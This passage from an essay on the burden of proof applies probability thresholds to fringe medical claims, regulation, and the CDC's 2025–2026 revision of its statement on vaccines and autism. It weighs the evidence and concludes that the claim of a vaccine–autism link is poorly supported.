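The same tally would count heavily against a more extreme sceptic. Anyone who gave each claim a one-in-a-million chance would have expected only 0.001 true claims in total, so ten successes would show that those priors were far too low. The historical objection is therefore a good argument against extremely low priors for claims in general, but not against low ones.

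Even a correct average can combine groups with very different success rates. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claims contradicted only a popular explanation and nine of these proved true, while the other 900 contradicted well-tested laws and one proved true. The success rates would be 9 per cent and about 0.1 per cent. Meteorites, handwashing and ulcer bacteria all belong in the first group, so we can infer little from them about a remedy that can work only if basic chemistry is wrong.

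To make a fair count, researchers would have to choose claims without knowing how they turned out. They could, for example, list every claim that reviewers or editorials in certain journals called impossible in a given period, follow each one for 50 years, and have people who did not know the outcome judge how strongly experts had rejected it. They would also need rules for claims that were partly right, such as those of Chladni, who was right about falling stones but wrong about the size of fireballs. Nobody appears to have made such a count. The nearest equivalents are Djulbegovic's complete sets of registered trials, but those cover treatments that researchers already thought worth testing.

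### Doubting a claim and refusing to test it

Setting a prior too low is usually easier to correct than refusing to look at evidence, because strong evidence can overcome a low prior, as the bracelet examples showed. But a doctor who gave the bacterial theory of ulcers a 10 per cent chance in 1982 and then ignored every study would still give it a 10 per cent chance.

Thagard describes a cancer researcher who thought Marshall's theory "totally crazy" but worth demolishing. After investigating it, he concluded that the bacteria are a major factor in stomach cancer as well as ulcers. By contrast, Guillaume DeLuc, a Swiss critic of Chladni, attended one of Howard's talks on the chemistry of fallen stones, then published another attack that did not mention the results.

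The Greek doctor John Lykoudis met a similar refusal. According to Atwood, Lykoudis began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958, and eventually claimed to have cured nearly all of some 30,000 patients. In 1967 he asked the government to arrange a trial in which 50 patients would take his pill and 50 the usual treatment. He said he could understand the experts' refusal to approve the pill, but not their refusal to test it. The government turned him down, and a medical association later fined him.

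The experts had good reasons to doubt him. He sold his own pill, relied on testimonials and could not say which bacteria it killed. Atwood compares him to Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with enzymes, diet and coffee enemas, and who also pleaded for a proper test. Researchers eventually compared Gonzalez's regimen with chemotherapy in patients with pancreatic cancer. Patients who chose chemotherapy lived for a median of 14 months, compared with 4.3 months for those who chose the regimen.

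No health service can test every pill a doctor invents, and Lykoudis's records are too poor to show how well his worked. But the trial he proposed was small and could have been decisive. If relapse rates had matched those in the Austrian trial, ulcers would have returned in about 43 of the 50 patients on the usual treatment and in one of the 50 on his pill.

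## Choosing a treatment or advising the public before the evidence is in

Lykoudis never got his trial, so ulcer patients in 1967 had to decide about his pill without one. A patient could reasonably think the pill probably did not work and still take it, risking some money and a few weeks for a chance to end years of pain. The Greek government faced a different decision, because its approval might have led thousands of people to give up treatments that were helping them.

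### When one mistake costs more than the other

A prudential burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence that falls on one side because a mistake in its favour would do more harm than a mistake against it. An evidential burden depends only on plausibility. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of a criminal trial, where the prosecution must supply the evidence because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. The same reasoning can also favour assuming danger. Someone who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should treat it as loaded.

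Pigliucci and Boudry add that plausibility still matters when the possible harm is serious. Even a small chance that mobile phones cause cancer might justify precautions, but that depends on how small the chance is. Otherwise we would have to take precautions against every harm that somebody could imagine.

### The decision threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a treatment works, *B* the benefit if it does, and *C* the harm if it does not, both compared with the best thing the patient could do instead. On average, using the treatment gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worth using when

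*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the patient should use it when

***p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)**

The same rule explains why criminal courts demand so much evidence. The English judge William Blackstone said it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

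The table applies the threshold to four medical choices, with invented figures.

| Choice | Gain if it works (*B*) | Loss if it does not (*C*) | Use it if its chance of working exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A £20 bracelet for migraine | £4,980 | £20 | 0.4% |
| A herbal remedy that delays cancer surgery | 10 points on the chance of survival | 20 points on the chance of survival | 67% |
| An experimental drug for a dying patient | 21 months of life | 1 month of life | 4.5% |
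| The new migraine pill, for someone with mild attacks | £100 | £400 | 80% |

The bracelet's buyer would pay £5,000 to be rid of migraine. The buyer spends the £20 whether or not the bracelet works, so it is the loss if the bracelet fails and is subtracted from the benefit if it works. If the bracelet has one chance in 1,000 of working, it is worth buying only for less than £5. If a friend gives it away, the threshold probability is zero, so any chance of it working is enough to justify trying it.

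The herbal remedy itself may be as harmless as the bracelet, but trying it first delays surgery, which is harmful. Suppose surgery now would save 90 per cent of patients and surgery in three months only 70 per cent. A patient who tries the remedy first has a 100 per cent chance of survival if it works and a 70 per cent chance if it fails. Delaying surgery would make sense only if the patient thought the remedy more likely than not to work, and no one should be nearly that confident in an untested remedy for cancer.

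A dying patient expects to live for three months. A drug would extend that to two years if it worked, but its side effects would shorten it to two months if it did not. A drug with a 10 per cent chance of working is then worth taking, although it will probably fail. But this holds only if nothing better is available. Among patients with pancreatic cancer, median survival was 9.7 months shorter for those who chose Nicholas Gonzalez's regimen than for those who chose chemotherapy. If the treatments caused the whole difference, and the regimen would have given patients five years had it worked, it needed a 17 per cent chance of working to be worth choosing over chemotherapy.

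The last row shows that it can be reasonable to refuse a treatment that will probably work. This person values relief at £500 a year, but the pill causes drowsiness that is as bad as losing £400. The pill would need an 80 per cent chance of working to be worth taking, and its chance is only 70 per cent. Someone with severe migraine, however, should take it. A doctor can estimate the probability, but only the patient knows how much the relief and the drowsiness matter.

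### Vast promises and tiny chances

The threshold falls towards zero as the promised benefit grows, and a dishonest seller can exploit this. Suppose he charges £100 for a pill that he says will add 1,000 years of healthy life. If each year is worth £10,000 to the customer, the threshold is only 1 in 100,000. If the customer thinks the chances are lower than that, the seller can claim that the same pill adds a million years, which lowers the threshold to 1 in 100 million.

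The French mathematician Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning in the seventeenth century to argue for belief in God. Belief requires little sacrifice and the reward is endless happiness, so even a small chance that God exists seems to justify believing. Pigliucci and Boudry object that the idea of God punishing unbelievers comes from a particular theology, which is part of what is in dispute. They add that a perfect being might equally forgive sceptics or congratulate them on their critical thinking.

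The seller's pill needs a different answer because he can promise a million years as easily as a thousand, which makes the larger promise less believable. If a promise a thousand times larger is also a thousand times less likely to be true, the customer has no more reason to pay. The probability might not fall this fast, but it is reasonable to assume it does when the seller raises his offer whenever a customer hesitates.

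There may also be a limit to how much any outcome is worth to one person. If nothing is worth more than £10 million to the customer, the threshold never drops below 1 in 100,000. This argument is less convincing when the promise is to save other people, since saving a million lives seems far better than saving a thousand.

The naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. That rule would defeat the seller's argument, but it would also imply that drivers needn't wear seat belts, since the chance of a serious crash on any one journey is much smaller than that. In medicine, a simpler reply is usually enough. The same £100 could go to a promising trial or a proven treatment, so the customer should compare the pill with those rather than with doing nothing.

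### What regulators demand

Patients can rarely work out these probabilities themselves. The legal scholar Iyioha (2010), in *Law's Dilemma*, points out that people who buy health products lack the tools to judge them, and that regulation exists partly to protect these buyers. Regulators do this by deciding what sellers must show before they can sell a product.

| Product | What the seller must show first |
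|---|---|
| New drug in the US, the EU or the UK | That it is safe enough and that it works |
| Experimental drug for a dying patient, under a 2018 US law | That it has completed a first-stage safety trial |
| Dietary supplement in the US | No proof that it works, but the seller may not claim that it treats a disease |
| Highly diluted homeopathic product, under the EU's 2001 simplified scheme | Quality and safety, but not that it works |

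In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the US, the US began to require proof that drugs work. The company must provide this proof because one wrong approval can harm very many people. The rule also makes patients wait years for drugs that do work. The delay is worst for people who will die before the trials finish, so a lower standard of proof makes sense for them.

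Under a 1994 US law, the government must show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from the market. This rule suits cheap, harmless products, but not those that people take in place of effective treatment.

The EU's homeopathic scheme accepted products for swallowing or external use if they contained no more than one part in 10,000 of the starting tincture and the label named no illness. High dilution is good evidence that a remedy is safe, and also the main reason to doubt that it works. A regulator can allow the sale of a product it thinks useless without contradicting itself, but customers may take registration as a sign of approval.

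Iyioha argues that regulators should not make randomised trials the only test of complementary medicine. She says that when Britain legally recognised osteopathy and chiropractic in the 1990s, practitioners had to give up the esoteric ideas behind them. She also cites studies in which 30 to 40 per cent of the services that doctors recommend had little or no good evidence to support them, but that is a reason to test more of conventional medicine. She is right that patients may value a practitioner's time and attention, and these should count as benefits. But patients still need to know how likely a treatment is to help, and a trial can measure that whatever theory the practitioner holds.

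For suspected harms, some regulators apply the precautionary principle, which Pigliucci and Boudry describe as putting the burden of proof on those who say that a new product or policy is *not* harmful. The threshold also applies here, so a ban that would prevent harm *D* if the suspicion is right, and cause loss *L* if it is wrong, is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds *L*/(*D* + *L*). For a food colouring that is easy to replace, *L* is tiny, so a slight suspicion may be enough to justify a ban. Caution is much harder to define when avoiding the product is also dangerous, as it is with vaccines.

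### The CDC's change of mind

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to tell parents that studies had shown "no link" between vaccines and autism, as quoted in Public Citizen's *Autism and Vaccines*. On 19 November 2025, the agency replaced that advice. The new version of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* says that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, because research has "not ruled out" a link with the vaccines given to infants. The CDC answers to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who campaigned against vaccines for years before taking office.

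The CDC's best evidence comes from official reviews. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found no data on whether the whooping cough vaccine causes autism. In 2012 it called the evidence on vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal relationship. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 reached the same conclusion, and the 2021 review found no new studies. The 2012 committee had found only one study, which reported an association, but discounted it because it used voluntary reports of side effects and had no unvaccinated comparison group.

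The 2014 reviewers also considered a study in which parents reported autism three times as often in children who had received the hepatitis B vaccine in their first month as in other children. The reviewers still judged the evidence for a link insufficient. The CDC concludes that, for each of the seven vaccines given in the first year of life, no study supports the claim that it does not cause autism. It adds that autism diagnoses have risen along with the number of infant vaccines. It accepts that this correlation proves nothing, but thinks it deserves more study.

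The CDC concedes that reviewers found strong evidence of no association for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. But it objects that all the studies are observational, that they may have missed unusually vulnerable children, and that some come from countries with different vaccination schedules.

This is partly correct. The reviewers did reach those verdicts, and the claim that "vaccines do not cause autism" covers several vaccines that researchers have hardly studied individually.

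In the FactCheck.org article *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, the Danish epidemiologist Anders Hviid called the CDC page "a reversal of the burden of proof". David Mandell, a professor of psychiatry, compared it to complaining that nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist, or that driving during pregnancy doesn't cause autism. Mandell also explained that the MMR studies are observational because it would be unethical to withhold from children, for a trial, a vaccine that prevents dangerous diseases.

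A good search that finds nothing can make a negative very probable, so the paediatrician Paul Offit conceded too much when he said that scientists can never prove a negative. Researchers looking for a link between vaccines and autism first studied MMR, then the mercury-based preservative thimerosal, then aluminium, which makers add to some vaccines to strengthen the immune response, and the number of vaccines given. The American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, with over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and says that they show no link.

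### What the main studies could detect

The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism began with a 1998 report on 12 children, which the journal later retracted because of misconduct. In a 2019 study of 657,461 Danish children by Hviid and colleagues, those who had the vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). How strongly this counts against a link depends on how large the supposed effect is.

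| Supposed increase in autism from MMR | How many times more probable the Danish result is if there is no effect |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 1 million |
| 10% | About 200 |
| 5% | About 9 |
| 1% | About 1.4 |

Someone who had given a 10 per cent increase in risk a generous 1 in 20 chance beforehand should now give it about 1 in 4,000. But the study provides almost no evidence about an increase of 1 per cent. It would therefore probably have missed the effect of a vaccine that doubled the risk in one child in 100 and left the rest unaffected, unless those children belonged to a group that the researchers examined separately. One group they examined separately was children whose siblings had autism, and they found no increase there.

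These ratios are also reliable only if the comparison was fair. Parents who notice early signs of autism may delay the vaccine, which would make it look safer than it is. *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link* (Dolan, 2026) describes newer research, led by Todd Burstain, that tried to address such timing problems. It used the health records of more than 2.5 million children and found no increased risk of autism after MMR before the age of two.

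Hviid also co-wrote the Danish aluminium study, published in July 2025, which covered more than 1.2 million children. Each extra milligram of aluminium from vaccines was associated with a 7 per cent lower rate of neurodevelopmental disorders, with a confidence interval from 3 to 10 per cent lower. The CDC picks out a different result from the study's supplement, a 67 per cent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram among children born between 2007 and 2018.

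The journal's editor replied that the secondary analyses contained more than 540 comparisons. If aluminium did nothing, about 27 of them would still be statistically significant by chance. At least one alarming result was therefore almost certain to appear in the supplement whether or not aluminium is harmful, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The main finding is also limited, because it comes mostly from comparing children who received more aluminium with children who received less, and few received none.

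### Does "not ruled out" justify suspending judgement?

The evidence differs so much between vaccines that one answer cannot cover them all.

| Vaccine | Direct studies of autism | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MMR | Many large studies, with no link | Hardly needed |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | Too little to accept or reject a link | No link with aluminium |
| Hepatitis B | One weak study that reported a link | No link with aluminium or thimerosal |
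| Hib (a cause of meningitis) and pneumococcal | None that settles it, according to the CDC | No link with aluminium |
| Polio, rotavirus and flu | None that settles it, according to the CDC | Less, since these contain no aluminium |

FactCheck.org also cites a 2013 study that found no link with the total number of proteins and sugars in various early vaccines.

Every claim with a probability above zero is "not ruled out", so the phrase gives no reason to move towards the middle of the scale. Pigliucci and Boudry discuss how Senator Joseph McCarthy used the same reasoning when he accused a man of communist sympathies because there was "nothing in the files to disprove" them. They note that such an argument can be reasonable when background knowledge supports the conclusion. For example, a biologist can assume that a new species uses DNA before anyone has checked. For vaccines, background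 knowledge counts against the conclusion.

"Inadequate to accept or reject" is a better reason for caution, but it describes the studies, not how likely the side effect is to be real. The 2012 report gave that verdict for 135 of the 158 possible vaccine side effects it examined. If the verdict meant an even chance, we would expect about 67 of them to be real, which is implausibly many.

The whooping cough vaccine resembles the new migraine pill, which had no trial of its own but was related to drugs with a good record. The related vaccines and shared ingredients that researchers have tested show no link with autism, and in twin studies genes account for most of the variation in autism risk. It seems reasonable to put the probability that the vaccine noticeably raises the risk at well under 1 per cent, though that figure is a judgement. A person can accept that estimate and still say that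 no direct study has settled the matter.

### What a public denial should have to show

Before a health agency denies an effect, the denial should be very probable on all the evidence, and the studies behind it should have been able to detect an effect large enough to matter. The agency should claim no more than those studies support. Requiring it to rule out every possible effect would be too strict, because it could then never tell the public that anything was safe, or even that the migraine bracelet doesn't cause autism.

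The harm that advice could do matters too. About 3.2 per cent of American children have an autism diagnosis, or 3,200 in every 100,000. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that MMR raises that number by 2 per cent, the top of the Danish interval. The expected increase is then 0.64 diagnoses per 100,000 children. Suppose also that, without the vaccine, one child in 100 would catch measles, or 1,000 in every 100,000. At the usual American rates, about 200 of those 1,000 would go to hospital and between one and three would die. Advice that leads parents to refuse the vaccine therefore needs far stronger evidence than the fact that nobody has ruled out a link.

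The CDC says health agencies repeated the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy. A wish to reassure people is not evidence for the statement, and an agency that overstates its case may lose the trust it needs later. The claim that MMR does not cause autism easily meets the standard. For the infant vaccines, it would be more accurate to say that researchers have studied some of them less directly, and that the evidence so far gives no good reason to suspect them.

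The CDC holds the two sides to different standards. It faults the MMR research for being observational, yet it gives weight to a 2014 study that only compared the national rise in autism with the rise in vaccine aluminium. It is also wrong to say that authorities "ignored" the studies supporting a link for the whooping cough and hepatitis B vaccines. By its own account, official reviewers considered those studies and judged them inadequate.

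### From the web page to the vaccination schedule

The agency's statements were inconsistent. Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) reported that other CDC pages still denied any link. The new page kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the heading remained because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose vote had helped Kennedy into office.

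At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Erica Schwartz, the nominee to run the CDC, accepted that there was "overwhelming evidence" that vaccines do not cause autism. She did not commit to removing a CDC web page that called this claim not evidence-based, according to ABC News' *Dr. Erica Schwartz faces questions about vaccines at CDC director confirmation hearing* (2026). Later that month, the CDC changed the page's footnote to say that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, and Senator Cassidy said he would support her. The page still called the claim not evidence-based, as Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*.

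Meanwhile the dispute had spread to the vaccines themselves. CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* reports that early in 2026 the CDC announced it would cut the number of immunisations it recommends for children from 17 to 11. In March a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against the changes. On 10 August President Donald Trump signed an order that again called for fewer recommended vaccines. Mosbergen (2026) explains in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* that the order also called for splitting MMR into separate injections and pressed states to loosen their requirements. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF expected little immediate effect, because courts had blocked similar moves and many states were setting their own policies.

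Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. A week later, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research programme had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link. Burstain's study of MMR, which also found no link, followed in the autumn.

Both burdens of proof therefore fall on those who want to cut back the schedule. Their claim about autism is the less plausible one, and acting on it wrongly would expose children to diseases that the vaccines prevent. Splitting MMR would also delay children's protection against at least one of the three diseases. Kennedy's programme could still produce evidence that changes how likely the claim is. In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), the autism researcher Eric Fombonne said that before trusting a new finding from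 the CDC, he would need an analysis plan fixed in advance and the full release of the data and code.
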